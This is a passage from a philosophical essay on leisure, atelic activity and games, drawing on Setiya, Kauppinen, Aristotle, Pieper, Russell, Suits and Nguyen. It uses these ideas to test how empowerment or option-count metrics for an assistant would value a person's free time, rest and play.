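He thinks most people don't need to change what they do, but should value the atelic side of it. He will go on writing articles, but in order to do philosophy and not just to finish the article. He also says in *Midlife* that it would be a mistake to spend all day reading Wordsworth or playing golf when there are urgent things to do.

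Ridge doubts that atelic activities are as inexhaustible as Setiya claims. In Endless Ping-Pong, an example from Bernard Suits, the players try to keep the ball in play for as long as they can. The game has no finishing point, but eventually someone gets tired and misses, which shows that atelic activities end too. The players can start another rally, but Setiya could also start another article, and that prospect was what troubled him. The example doesn't quite answer Setiya's argument, though, because he was complaining about activities that end when people succeed, and the rally ends when someone fails.

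Setiya also discusses the regret people in midlife often feel about careers they never tried and places they will never see. According to MIT News, he answers that missing out is a consequence of living in a world with many things worth wanting. To avoid it, a person would have to care about only one thing. So Ana may have fewer options at fifty than at twenty without having made a mistake. But this doesn't show that options are worthless, because his consolation depends on the things she missed being worth having.

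### Kauppinen: what walks and barbecues lack

Kauppinen agrees that success in individual projects isn't enough to make a life meaningful, but he doesn't think strongly atelic activities can give a life meaning on their own either. He calls an activity strongly atelic if it has no aim beyond itself and is complete whenever someone does it.

Kauppinen assumes that a meaningful life deserves certain attitudes, such as pride, fulfillment, admiration and a sense of purpose. He then imagines a "Slacker Solution" to the midlife crisis, in which someone gives up his career and spends his life going for walks, smoking weed and hanging out. He argues that if a series of achievements falls short when one looks at life as a whole, a series of non-achievements surely does too. He also gives the example of George Bailey, the hero of *It's a Wonderful Life*. Reminding Bailey that he could have a deep experience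 dancing with his wife would not have kept him from jumping off the bridge, because he believed he had failed the people who depended on him.

Kauppinen also objects to Setiya's advice to look for the atelic side of a project. Suppose a philosopher is trying to solve a puzzle about knowledge. To do philosophy for its own sake, she has to take the puzzle seriously, and he thinks she can't coherently do that while believing that it makes no difference whether she solves it. He adds that futility is contagious. If an accountant who uses complex mathematics to cheat pensioners starts to doubt the meaning of his life, concentrating on the mathematics won't help him.

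Kauppinen also denies that finishing a project always removes it from a person's life. A degree can help someone see what is worth pursuing next and put her in a position to pursue it. Skills from earlier projects improve her chances in later ones. Some aims have no final stage, as when a musician masters one technique and finds there is always more to learn. An option count would capture much of this progress, because much of it is an increase in what the person can do.

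Kauppinen's second category covers activities that matter but don't consist in making progress. An activity is weakly atelic if it has an aim distinct from itself that people can realize only by doing the activity, and only for as long as they keep doing it. A canal stays dug after the digging ends, but taking responsibility for a town's abandoned pets has no finishing point. The work still has a purpose, and a person can do it well or badly. Even keeping an animal shelter's accounts can add meaning to the life of a volunteer who does it as part of caring for the animals, whereas a hired bookkeeper might do the same sums just for the money.

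Kauppinen's best example is friendship. Some people are having a barbecue and talking nonsense. Whether this is time with friends depends partly on whether they have been through good and bad times together, and whether they would stand by one of the group who lost a job. According to Kauppinen, the value of the afternoon depends on these other moments too, so he thinks that people can't find meaning by living only in the present.

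### What Setiya could say in reply

Setiya wants only some of the important things in a life to be atelic, so he isn't recommending the slacker's life, as Kauppinen acknowledges. Setiya could also question Kauppinen's test, which is based on pride and admiration. People take these attitudes mainly toward what someone has achieved or taken responsibility for, so the test will favor projects and commitments. Kauppinen chose them because people feel this way about those who have led clearly meaningful lives, such as the poet Anna Akhmatova. But something can be good for its own sake without earning anyone's admiration, and Kauppinen distinguishes meaning from other goods, such as enjoyment. So even if an evening of quartets did nothing for the meaning of Ana's life, it could still be better than an evening of blank waiting.

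The claim that futility is contagious looks too strong. Ridge's counterexample is Twister, a party game in which the players have to try hard not to fall over, although the fun comes when they all collapse. They pursue a goal seriously without thinking it has any value, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls striving play. Kauppinen's accountant doesn't show that a worthless goal spoils an activity, because cheating pensioners is worse than worthless. If he did equally hard sums for a puzzle magazine, he could enjoy them without caring much whether anyone got the answers.

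Ridge's example helps Setiya, but it also suggests that people don't need atelic activities, because they can pursue telic ones in a playful spirit instead. This is harder when the goal obviously matters, as it does for someone looking for a cure for cancer. Ridge allows for mixed cases, in which a person values the result and also pursues it partly for the sake of the pursuit. Ana's friends are probably like this when they try to get through a difficult finale.

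Setiya could also accept most of what Kauppinen says about weakly atelic activities, since two of Setiya's favorite examples, parenting and philosophizing, fit Kauppinen's definition. They would still disagree about whether such activities are complete at each moment. Kauppinen seems to be right about friendship. An hour of laughter with strangers one never sees again isn't an hour of friendship, even if it feels the same. But it doesn't follow that an hour with friends is valuable because of what it leads to. An evening of quartets can be part of a friendship without being a means to it, much as the slow movement is part of a quartet and not just a way to reach the finale.

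This makes it harder to compare Ana's two evenings while holding everything afterwards fixed. If the four players stay close only because they keep meeting, a Tuesday spent waiting at home weakens their friendship a little, so her position on Wednesday is slightly different. An option count might reflect the loss, because friends can lend her a car or tell her about a job. But if she had her own car and a good recruiter, she might get the same score without the friends.

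## Leisure as distinct from free time and rest

In everyday English, "leisure" can mean an evening off, a nap or a game of tennis. These are three different things, and they affect an option count differently. Free time is the time left after paid work, household work and bodily needs, however a person uses it. It is a resource, like money. Rest is a pause that restores the ability to act. Leisure, as Aristotle and Josef Pieper understood it, is time spent on activities worth choosing for their own sake.

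A person can have leisure, free time or rest without the other two. If Ana spends an evening just waiting for it to pass, she has free time but no leisure. A coffee break at the office gives her some rest, but it isn't free time because it is part of her working day. If playing a difficult quartet wears her out, she has had leisure but no rest.

### Busy in order to have leisure

The Greek word for leisure, *schole*, is also the root of "school", as Saint-Andre (2019) mentions in *Aristotle Research Report #10*. The word for business, *ascholia*, is *schole* with a negative prefix. Greek speakers therefore named work as the absence of leisure, the reverse of how English speakers usually explain leisure, as time away from work.

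In Book 7 of *Politics*, Aristotle divides life into business and leisure, and into war and peace. He argues that people should go to war for the sake of peace and do business for the sake of leisure. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that nobody wants war for its own sake, and that a man who attacked a friendly state just to have battles would seem utterly bloodthirsty. Politics is not leisure either, he says, because politicians want something beyond taking part in it, such as office or honor.

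Aristotle held that war is for the sake of peace and work is for the sake of leisure. According to Solmsen, in *Leisure and Play in Aristotle's Ideal State*, only the second half of this formula was new. Plato had already said that war is for the sake of peace, but he divided a citizen's life into serious work and play. Aristotle grouped play with work, as a break that relieves the strain, and treated leisure as a separate category. Solmsen doubts that anyone outside philosophical circles observed such a strict distinction.

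Aristotle uses Sparta, which trained its citizens for war and little else, as a warning. He says such states do well while they are fighting but lose their edge in peacetime, like unused iron. He blames the lawgivers, who never taught the citizens how to live at leisure. In his view, business requires courage and endurance, leisure requires philosophy, and both require moderation and justice. He thinks people need moderation and justice even more when life is comfortable, because comfort makes them insolent.

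Aristotle thinks people can be bad at leisure, which makes it different from free time. Mauri (2018) writes in *La skholé aristotélica como condición de la excelencia humana* that having the time takes only good fortune, while spending it on fine activities takes education. Aristotle uses the word *schole* for both. Solmsen notes that in the middle books of *Politics* it often means having time for public affairs because one doesn't have to earn a living. In the last two books it means freedom from both private and political duties, for the sake of what is fine.

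### Amusement as a medicine

In Book 8 of *Politics*, Aristotle asks what people should do when they are at leisure. He rules out amusement, because that would make amusement the purpose of life, which he finds inconceivable. He thinks amusement belongs to the working part of life, because people who work hard need to relax. Lawgivers should therefore introduce amusements at suitable times, as medicines.

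Medicine is a good comparison for things with instrumental value. A patient takes it because she is ill, the right dose depends on how ill she is, and a healthy person has no use for it. On this account, Ana's early night and an hour of silly television both work like medicine, and she needs them most in the weeks when she works hardest.

Aristotle thinks leisure, by contrast, brings happiness by itself, because a busy person is pursuing an end she hasn't reached, while happiness is an end. This is close to the tense test for complete activities, and it explains why he doesn't think a busy life can be happy just because the work is going well.

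Aristotle admits that people easily confuse amusement with the highest end, because they pursue neither for the sake of a future good. The pleasures of amusement relieve toil that is already over. This complicates the view that people rest to prepare for later work. Ana may collapse on the sofa because today was awful, without thinking about how she will perform in the morning.

Aristotle's *Ethics* raises a harder problem. He observes that people seem to choose pleasant amusements for their own sake, since amusements do them more harm than good by leading them to neglect their health and property. Someone who keeps playing dice while his house falls into disrepair can hardly be playing for the benefits. If being chosen for its own sake is what gives an activity final value, playing dice has as good a claim to it as philosophy.

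Aristotle replies that a happy life is a virtuous one, that virtue takes exertion, and that serious things are better than laughable ones. He adds that anyone, even a slave, can enjoy bodily pleasures, though nobody would grant a slave a share in happiness. The remark about slaves is ugly, and the rest of the reply relies on a ranking of activities that many people, including Bernard Suits, would dispute. But Aristotle is right that a man may play dice for its own sake even if it isn't worth his evenings, which is why the definition of leisure requires an activity *worth* choosing for itself. Even perfect knowledge of people's motives would therefore not be enough to measure how much leisure they had.

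### What is music for?

Aristotle tests his account of leisure on the school curriculum. Greek children usually learned reading and writing, gymnastics, music and sometimes drawing. Reading and writing help people make money, run a household, learn other things and take part in politics. Drawing makes them better judges of artists' work, and gymnastics gives them health and strength. Music does none of this, so Aristotle concludes that earlier generations included it for the enjoyment of leisure. He quotes Odysseus, who says life is at its best when merry guests sit in a hall listening to a minstrel.

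This is an argument by elimination, and it would fail if music turned out to be useful. A few chapters later, Aristotle himself says that music is useful, both for relaxing people and for shaping their characters. It can shape character because melodies and rhythms imitate qualities such as anger, courage and gentleness, and listeners come to share the feelings they hear. Solmsen finds that Aristotle says a lot about how music educates and rather little about its value in leisure, and thinks Aristotle recommends it for leisure because it fosters good character there too.

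Aristotle lists education, amusement and the enjoyment of leisure as separate uses of music and says that music seems to serve all three. He denies that the third suits boys, because it is an end and they are not yet complete. The same song can therefore train a child, relax a tired worker and give someone at leisure what she wants from it. Enjoying music at leisure may also improve her character without that being the purpose, so the value of a citizen's evening of music need not lie in making her a better citizen.

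Aristotle then asks why children should learn to play music when they could just listen to professionals. He has heard that the Spartans can tell good melodies from bad without having learned music, and he notes that the poets never show Zeus singing or playing the lyre. He answers that people who have never performed can hardly become good judges of performance, and that children need something to do. But he thinks children should stop before they reach the standard of professional contests and should avoid instruments that take great skill.

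Ana's viola playing might well fail that last requirement. Aristotle also says that older people may be excused from playing if they learned enough in youth to enjoy music. But her quartet plays without an audience or a fee, so it meets the condition he cares about most, the purpose of the activity. He thinks the same action can be free if someone does it for herself, for her friends or for the sake of excellence, and servile if she does it because others tell her to. Mauri connects this to Aristotle's dislike of professional performance, where the player aims at the listeners' pleasure instead of her own excellence.

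### Only for philosophers?

It isn't clear that Aristotle would call an evening of quartets leisure in the strict sense. In the *Ethics* he says that contemplation, or thinking about truths in order to understand them, is the only activity people love for itself alone, because it produces nothing beyond itself. Few people can live a life of contemplation, yet in the *Politics* he says the best life is the same for each person and for the city as a whole. Deng (2024), in *Aristotle and the Problem of Universal Accessibility in Leisure*, sees a conflict between the two claims and reviews the attempts to resolve it.

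Some scholars say that Aristotle has two concepts of leisure, a contemplative one for philosophers and a more practical one for everyone else. Deng objects that this brings in an old dispute about whether happiness is purely intellectual or includes the moral virtues, and so leaves no single answer to how people should live. Other scholars extend contemplation to include ordinary thinking, such as working out a chess move or reading a novel. Deng objects that people read and play chess for external purposes, such as pleasure or friendship.

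The objection about chess is weak on Aristotle's own terms, because he doesn't regard pleasure as a product of the activity. A chess game can also be part of a friendship, as Ana's quartets are.

Deng's own solution is to compare leisure to a *hexis*, a stable condition of having abilities, whether or not one is using them. Everyone has such abilities, so everyone can have leisure, and they can use it well or badly, as the Spartans showed. If Deng is right, leisure would be something like a capacity, which would make it much easier to include in an option count.

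But Deng's solution, which treats leisure as a disposition, gives up what made leisure worth having. Aristotle says that leisure itself contains happiness, and in *Book 10* of the *Ethics* he denies that happiness is a disposition, since someone who slept all his life could still have a disposition. Deng's account describes *schole* in the sense of having time and being fit to use it, but not the leisure that people do business to obtain.

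Solmsen's evidence is more persuasive. If Aristotle had wanted every citizen to live like a philosopher, he would have recommended intellectual studies for their leisure, but Book 8 recommends music. Roochnik (2008), in *Aristotle's Defense of the Theoretical Life*, argues against Solmsen and others that Book 7 as a whole decisively favors the theoretical life. Both could be right, since contemplation may be the best activity while music is the best that most citizens can manage. The broader reading is enough for Ana, who needs only some activity worth choosing for itself, even if it isn't the best one.

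### Pieper: a break still belongs to work

Pieper published *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* in 1948, when Germans were still rebuilding their bombed cities. He opens by admitting that it looks like a bad time to discuss leisure, but replies that people rebuilding a house also have to decide how they mean to live in it.

Josef Pieper thought that modern societies were turning into a world of "total work", in which everything has to be useful and people are nothing more than their jobs. He thought that even thinking had become a kind of labor. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant had praised philosophy as hard work and distrusted anyone who claimed simply to see the truth. Pieper preferred a medieval distinction between *ratio*, which searches, compares and draws conclusions, and *intellectus*, which takes in what is there, as an eye takes in a landscape. He held that human knowledge needs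 both, and that people who recognize only the effort come to believe that something is good because it is difficult.

Pieper sees leisure as primarily an attitude, a receptive calm in which a person stops trying to master things and lets them be. Neither a holiday nor doing nothing guarantees it, because Pieper follows medieval writers who regarded idleness as a restless refusal to be at peace with oneself. They saw that a person who is idle in this sense may also throw himself into work. Ana's blank waiting would be a mild case of this idleness.

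Pieper argues that a break taken in order to work better afterwards is still part of work, whether it lasts an hour, a day or a week, because its purpose and length depend on work. He accepts that leisure refreshes people, but argues that someone who seeks it only to recover strength for work will not find it. He compares this to evening prayer, which may help a believer sleep, although nobody could sincerely pray in order to fall asleep.

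This test is useful, but its result depends on whose purpose we ask about. Suppose Ana's employer gives her Tuesday evenings off because rested staff make fewer mistakes. If she spends them playing Haydn quartets because she loves Haydn, she still has leisure, even though her employer intends the time as rest for work. It would become a break only if she also came to see the playing as rest for work.

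Pieper traces leisure back to festivals, and festivals to worship. People set aside ground from ordinary use for a temple, and they set aside time in the same way for a feast day. To celebrate is to affirm that the world is good, and he thinks praising God is the fullest way to do so. He regards secular festivals, such as those of the French Revolution, as artificial.

Aristotle and Pieper agree that leisure is the purpose of work and not a part of it, but Aristotle emphasizes exertion and trained skill, while Pieper emphasizes receptivity. Playing in a quartet takes both. A player has to count and tune, but she also has to listen to the others and let the music carry her, and she plays worse if she tries to force it.

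### Slaves, gods and the four-hour day

The obvious objection to Aristotle is that his citizens' leisure depended on other people's work. He denies citizenship in his best city to craftsmen, traders and farmers, and he would like slaves to farm the land. He believed that some people are slaves by nature, and he gave women no share in ruling the city.

Solmsen considers it unfair to trace Aristotle's views to class prejudice. He argues that philosophers sincerely needed leisure and that many other Greeks longed for it too. In Euripides' *Ion*, for instance, the hero hesitates to leave his quiet life in a temple for a princely one in Athens, and leisure is the first good thing he would miss. This may clear Aristotle of bad faith, but it doesn't justify excluding farm slaves from leisure, and their exclusion looks worse if they longed for it too.

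Bertrand Russell's essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) separates the value of leisure from the way societies have distributed it. The old leisure class, he wrote, had no just claim to its advantages, yet it produced nearly everything we call civilization. Its leisure depended on the labor of the many, and he thought that labor was valuable because leisure is good, not because work is. He argued that modern machinery made it possible to keep the benefits of leisure without the injustice.

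Russell imagined a group of people who make all the pins the world needs by working eight hours a day, until an invention doubles what each of them can produce. Pins are already so cheap that hardly anyone would buy more. In a sensible world, he says, everyone in the trade would then work four hours. In the actual world, the workday stays at eight hours, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. Total free time is the same either way, but in the second case half the people are idle and the other half are overworked. Russell proposed a four-hour day for everybody.

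Aristotle raised the same possibility in Book 1 of *Politics*, where he wrote that if shuttles could weave and picks could play the lyre by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves.

Critics told Russell that people wouldn't know what to do with so much free time. He answered that if this was true, their civilization was to blame, and that education should give people tastes that would help them use it well. He thought city dwellers watched films and football because work left them too tired for anything more active, and that with more time they would dance and make things again.

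That prediction treats the shortage of leisure mainly as a shortage of time and energy. Snyder (2018), in *Leisure and Its Challenge to Liberalism*, finds a second obstacle in Alexis de Tocqueville's account of America in the 1830s. Fortunes were unstable, so even rich Americans had to keep working. But Americans also believed that work was honorable and idleness was not, so they would hardly have wanted a life of leisure even if they could have afforded one. A shorter working day gives people more time and energy but doesn't change that belief. Russell knew this and attacked the belief that work is virtuous as well as the long hours, but a government can shorten hours much faster than it can change what people respect.

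Pieper's critics complain that his account of leisure depends on religion. A nonbeliever can accept much of what he says about breaks, receptivity and time set aside from practical use without accepting that only God could make them worthwhile. Pieper would disagree, because he thought that leisure without worship decays into laziness and worship of work, but he gives no strong reason to think that it must. Four atheists who meet every Tuesday for years to play Haydn seem to do well without worship. They may be affirming that something in the world is good, but it could be the music rather than God.

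### Free time as a matter of justice

A government that followed Aristotle or Pieper would have to decide which activities are worthy enough to count as leisure, and citizens who disagreed would have reason to object. In *Free Time* (2016), the political theorist Julie Rose avoids this problem by treating free time as a resource that people need for nearly anything they might value, including prayer, politics, surfing and a second job. She defines it as the time people do not have to spend meeting their own basic needs or those of their dependents, whether through paid work, housework or personal care.

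Her argument starts from liberties that most liberals already accept. Citizens have a right to worship, associate and take part in politics, and a just society must give them a fair chance to exercise these rights. Because exercising them takes time, citizens are entitled to a fair share of free time as well as income.

Rose argues that money can't substitute for free time. A well-paid person may be able to buy time by working less, but many workers can't choose their hours, and nobody can pay someone else to sleep for her. Rose also argues that people need free time they can share. If Ana has an hour off at three in the morning on a Wednesday, she can't play a quartet unless the other three players are off too. For this reason, Rose defends some limits on when employers can demand work, like those that Sunday closing laws once imposed on religious grounds.

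Robert Goodin and three co-authors worked out a way to measure the resource in *Discretionary Time* (2008), which compares six rich countries. The usual method subtracts the hours people actually spend on work, housework and personal care from the 168 hours in a week. Goodin and his co-authors call the remainder spare time. They object that it makes a banker who chooses to work seventy hours look as deprived of time as a cleaner who has to. Their own measure subtracts only the hours that are necessary:

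discretionary time = 168 − necessary paid work − necessary household work − necessary personal care

Necessary paid work is the time a person would need to work, at her own wage, to bring her household up to the poverty line, set at half the median income. The calculation accounts for taxes, benefits and the cost of child care. Necessary household work is half the median time for households of the same type, and necessary personal care is 80 percent of the median time for the country.

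Suppose Ana earns 20 euros an hour after tax and needs 300 euros a week to reach the poverty line, which takes 15 hours of paid work. Households like hers spend a median of 18 hours a week on housework, and half of that, 9 hours, counts as necessary. The median for personal care is 70 hours, of which 80 percent, or 56 hours, counts as necessary. A colleague who is raising two children alone earns 12 euros an hour and needs 480 euros a week, which takes 40 hours of paid work. The colleague's necessary housework is 20 hours.

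| Hours per week | Ana, necessary | Ana, actual | Colleague, necessary | Colleague, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 15 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Household work | 9 | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| Personal care | 56 | 66 | 56 | 56 |
| Left over | 88 | 50 | 52 | 50 |

In this invented example, both women have 50 hours of spare time and may feel equally rushed. But Ana has 88 discretionary hours, 38 of which she spends on a higher income, a tidier home and longer sleep. Her colleague has 52 and almost no room to change anything. Goodin and his co-authors found the same pattern in their data, where single mothers had far less control over their time than childless couples with two earners.

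The cutoffs are conventions, and a higher poverty line would shrink everyone's discretionary time. The measure also assumes that Ana could work fifteen hours a week, but few employers would let her. Rose's point about fixed hours applies here too, because people don't have the time that only a more flexible labor market would give them.

### What an option count can register

*Discretionary Time: A New Measure of Freedom* proposes a measure that, like an option count, describes what Ana could do with her week. It gives the same result whether she spends her discretionary hours on music, working overtime or doing nothing.

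An option count reflects free time quite directly. Suppose Ana could do five jobs around the house, each of which takes an hour and leaves something permanently changed, such as a repaired lamp. With no free hours, the only possible outcome is no change, so her empowerment is 0 bits. With one free hour, she can do any one of the jobs or none, which makes 6 outcomes, or 2.58 bits. With two hours, there are 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits. An assistant trying to raise this number would have a reason to save Ana time, even without knowing which jobs she cares about. The count can also reflect shared time, since a job that takes two people becomes an option only when a friend is free in the same hour.

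A metric that counts options also registers rest, as Ana's early night showed, but only until she is fully rested. Aristotle treats amusement in roughly the same way, as a medicine whose value depends on how much a person needs it. How much real people recover from sleep, breaks and holidays is an empirical question.

Free time and rest are both means, and Aristotle thinks that means have a limit. As Roochnik explains his argument, external goods such as money are like tools. They are worth nothing until someone uses them, and how much is enough depends on what they are used for. People who pursue money or power for its own sake never have enough, because there is always more to get. Free time and a rested body are not external goods in quite the same way, but the same reasoning applies. Saving time without ever using it for anything worthwhile is like saving money without ever spending it.

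In the example of the five jobs, the count stops growing at five free hours, which are enough to do everything on the list and give 32 outcomes, or 5 bits. A sixth hour would not let Ana make any further lasting change, so a count of end points gives it no value. A count of trajectories would include both playing her viola in that hour and leaving it in its case, but would give the two the same weight. Aristotle would say that work like repairing the lamp is done for the sake of hours like the sixth.

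## Play and games as chosen restriction

Aristotle thought of amusement as a medicine for tired workers, but the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga ranked play much higher. In *Homo Ludens* (1949; first published in Dutch in 1938), he argues that play is older than culture and that law, poetry and science grew out of it.

Biologists and psychologists before Huizinga explained play as training for adult life, a release of spare energy or a way to relax. Huizinga objects that they all assume play must serve some purpose other than play, and that none of them explains why it is fun. He argues that nature could have given children the same benefits through mechanical exercises.

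In Johan Huizinga's account, play is voluntary, and play to order is at best an imitation of it. It happens outside ordinary life, in a limited time and place such as a card table or a tennis court. It has binding rules, brings no material profit and absorbs the player completely. Huizinga describes a four-year-old who was playing trains at the front of a row of chairs. When his father hugged him, the boy told him not to kiss the engine, or the carriages wouldn't think it was real. The boy took the game entirely seriously even though he knew he was pretending.

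Huizinga admits that play resists exact definition, and he applies the term broadly. His playgrounds include temples and courts of law, and he counts a harvest rite as play even if the worshippers believe the crops depend on it. According to *Homo Ludens: A Renewed Reading* (2022), later readers nonetheless took the six elements of his shortest definition as a test of what counts as play. One element is that play has its aim in itself, but Huizinga also says that a player wants to succeed by his own exertions. He doesn't explain how play can have its aim in itself when the player is always trying to achieve something.

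### Golf, part by part

*What Is a Game?* (1967), by the philosopher Bernard Suits, starts from the idea that players deliberately choose inefficient means. Someone who only wanted a ball in a hole would put it there by hand, but a golfer hits it with a stick from several hundred yards away.

He then rejects this as a definition. A golfer wants to sink the ball with a club in as few strokes as possible, and she does that as efficiently as she can. Playing sloppily wouldn't make golf more of a game. Golf is inefficient only as a way of getting a ball into a hole, so a definition has to separate that goal from the goal of winning.

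Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, defines game-playing with four elements, which he also uses in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). He names three of them after *ludus*, the Latin word for game. The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as the ball being in the hole in golf. A player who drops the ball in by hand has reached the prelusory goal but hasn't won.

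The lusory means are the permitted ways of reaching a game's goal, which in golf are strokes with a club. Constitutive rules forbid more efficient ways, such as carrying the ball. "Keep your eye on the ball" is not a constitutive rule, because a golfer who ignores it plays badly but is still playing golf.

The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of the constitutive rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place. Suits shows why a definition of game-playing needs this attitude with the example of a man who sees a murderer approaching a sleeping colleague. He has a loaded pistol but accepts an absolute rule against killing, so he runs over to grab the murderer's weapon and arrives too late. Like a golfer, he has a goal and refuses the most efficient way to reach it, but he is not playing a game. He accepts his rule because he thinks killing is wrong, whereas a golfer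 accepts the rules of golf so that she can play golf.

Suits also defines playing a game more briefly, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." This explains how a game can be played for its own sake even though the player is aiming at something. Ana tries to get the ball into the hole, but she cares about that only because trying to do it with a club is worth doing.

Suits's definition of a game doesn't require people to play for its own sake. In a review titled *Homo Ludens*, Kontos (1981) notes that Suits rejects the view that only amateurs really play games. A professional golfer accepts the rules because they make a round of golf possible, even if she wants the round for the prize money. Golf is a game for her, but not an activity done for its own sake.

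### What the rules do to an option count

Ana stands on a practice green with a ball and eight holes. By hand, she can put the ball into any hole, which gives her log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. With a putter, she hits the hole she aims at one time in four. Otherwise the ball stops on the grass, and we assume all her misses look alike. If we count only her putts, her empowerment is ¼ × 3 = 0.75 bits. Her goal-attainment power falls further, to log₂ (8 × (¼)²) = −1 bit, with the eight holes as goals, ζ at 2 and no discounting.

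A metric that counts only the permitted means therefore treats the rules of golf as a loss. By that measure, Ana would gain more than two bits by giving up the game and carrying the ball.

But the rule against carrying the ball exists only in Ana's intentions. She could pick it up at any time, and standard empowerment takes the maximum over everything she could do, so it stays at 3 bits whether she is putting or not. The score falls only if a designer leaves forbidden moves off the list of actions, or if the metric uses a model of her behavior that predicts she will stick to her putter. Heitzig and Potham's measure uses such a model. Depending on how the designer sets it up, the metric either leaves the game out or counts it as a handicap, and neither result reflects that she came to the green for the difficulty.

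### Chess and the moves that rules create

The rules of golf look like pure restrictions, because people could get balls into holes before anyone invented golf. Chess is a harder case. At the start, the board has 32 pieces and 32 empty squares, so someone who ignores the rules and moves one piece to any empty square can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 different arrangements, or 10 bits. Under the rules, White has 20 possible opening moves, or about 4.3 bits. Measured in bits, the rules remove more than half of the player's options.

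Counting the rules of chess only as restrictions is a mistake, because without them nobody could castle, give check or offer a draw. Without the rules, a child who slides a king two squares and puts a rook on its other side has moved two pieces but hasn't castled. *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (2018) distinguishes rules that regulate behavior people could engage in anyway, such as speed limits, from constitutive rules, which make new kinds of behavior possible.

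Critics have accused Suits of overlooking this. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell defends him against Rowan Tulloch, who argued that rules also produce actions and even shape the people who play. Mitchell replies that Suits himself called the rules constitutive and described them as marking out an area of play. *The Elements of Sport* supports this reply. In it, Suits calls games "new things to do" and says that they bring out skills, such as a good golf swing, that ordinary life gives no opportunity to use.

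Chess also raises a problem for the idea of a prelusory goal. The *New Statesman* (2019) gives the standard answer, that the goal is for the pieces to end up in a checkmate pattern. *Illusory checkmates* objects that nobody could know that any such position was achievable before people had played chess, and concludes that chess is not a game in Suits's sense. Excluding chess is a serious problem for a definition of games. Suits had a reply, because he allowed a prelusory goal to depend on concepts that the game itself creates. One needs the rules to recognize a checkmate, but one can set it up by hand without playing a game, as chess writers do, and in that sense the goal is still separate from winning.

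A fair count of Ana's options would therefore have to include moves as the rules of chess define them, such as castling. It should also include getting up and leaving, because she accepted the rules voluntarily and can stop. Before she sits down, it should include playing chess as one way she could spend her evening.

The practice green example shows how much this would help. Suppose the list has sixteen goals, eight for having the ball in a particular hole by any means and eight for having putted it there. Ana is certain to attain any of the first eight by placing the ball by hand, and has a one-in-four chance of attaining each of the others. Her goal-attainment power is log₂ (8 + 8 × (¼)²) = log₂ 8.5, or about 3.09 bits, so the game now raises her score instead of lowering it.

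It adds only 0.09 bits, though, and the amount depends on how easy the putts are. If Ana never missed, the sum would be 16 and her power would be 4 bits. A green with holes as wide as buckets would therefore score higher, though she would soon get bored there. Suits compares inventing a game to drawing a line between what players may and may not do. If the line is too loose, the game is too easy or stops being a game, and if it is too tight, nobody can play, as in a race where runners must stay on the track but the finish line is somewhere else. A good game needs a line between the two, but the count keeps rising as the game gets easier.

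### Wanting to win and wanting to try

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen builds on Suits by asking why people want to win. In achievement play, a person plays because she values winning. In striving play, she takes on the aim of winning for a while because she values the struggle. This reverses the usual order, in which people choose a means because they want the end. She can drop the aim when the game is over. The term "striving play" fits the Twister players in Ridge's example.

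The distinction between achievement and striving play differs from the one between final and instrumental value. An achievement player may want to win for its own sake or for the prize money. A striving player may enjoy the struggle itself, or may run races because the effort keeps her fit. Players can also have reasons unrelated to the contest. Hurka (2015) observes that even a typical game has properties that attract people to it but don't make it a game. Ana might play golf partly because the course is by the sea.

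Achievement and striving players are hard to tell apart during a game because striving players also try to win. In *The Grasshopper*, as Kontos explains, Suits uses the name "trifler" for someone who obeys the rules but doesn't pursue the goal, such as a person who makes legal chess moves just to form a pretty pattern. A cheat pursues the goal but ignores the rules. Ana is neither when she plays chess against a neighbor. She looks for the best move, gets annoyed when she misses it and would be insulted if he let her win.

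An assistant that inferred a chess player's goal from her behavior would probably conclude that she wanted to win. If it then told her the moves of a strong chess program, she would soon reach checkmate, but she wouldn't have won, because a player can win only by permitted means. Suits makes the same point about a golfer who gets a trophy by lying about his score. This kind of help fails even an achievement player, unless she wants only the trophy.

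The difference between achievement players and striving players shows up when the assistant stays within the rules. It could find Ana opponents she is sure to beat. Her wins would be real, and an achievement player might be content with them for a while. A striving player would have a dull evening, because she only tries to win for the sake of the struggle, which the assistant would have removed. She would be better off playing the neighbor, who beats her half the time.

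Kontos retells Suits's example of Edmund Hillary, who used the best equipment he could get to climb Everest but would have refused a helicopter. He wanted to climb the mountain, not just to be at the top. So a player can welcome help that makes her better at the game but refuse help that replaces playing it. A helper who knows only the end state she wants can't tell these two kinds of help apart.

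An assistant that wins on a player's behalf defeats the purpose of competing even if the struggle isn't what matters most. *A Vision of Paradise Lost* quotes philosophers of sport who think that competitions exist to produce a winner or to show who is better. If the assistant wins for her, the result no longer measures the player's ability.

### Children who take the long way round

Suits argued from invented examples. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether young children put in unnecessary effort when they play. In a retrieval experiment, 38 children aged four and five each did one task as a favor and another as play. In one task, a box of stickers sat on a carpet at the center of a spiral path marked with colored dots. In the other, some pencils stood in a cup on a low desk and others were stuck to the wall, with the highest reachable only by jumping.

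In the helping version, the experimenter said she needed the stickers or a pencil and asked the child to get them. In the play version, she suggested that the child play a game to get them. Of the 38 children, 31 took the easy way when helping, but 25 took a harder one when playing. The contrast was clearest with the stickers, where all 19 children who fetched them as a favor went straight to the box, while 12 of the 19 who were playing took a detour or made the task harder in some other way.

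The children at play weren't just being careless, since 11 of those 12 kept to the spiral and every child who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. One child walked the spiral backwards, and another went around it five times, at one point putting the stickers back before setting off again. This is very close to golf as Suits describes it, where players accept an arbitrary restriction and try to succeed efficiently within it.

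In one experiment, children chose where to start searching for a target. A ball could be in a single drawer or in a set of twelve, and a musical button could be on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. The children knew this, so it made sense to start with the smaller space. Among 40 four- and five-year-olds, 9 started with the larger space when they needed the target for something else, such as rolling the ball down a ramp. When the same children played hide-and-seek, 24 chose the larger space. In a replication with 40 other children, the numbers were 10 and 30. Nearly three-quarters of the children in each group correctly said that the smaller space would be easier to search.

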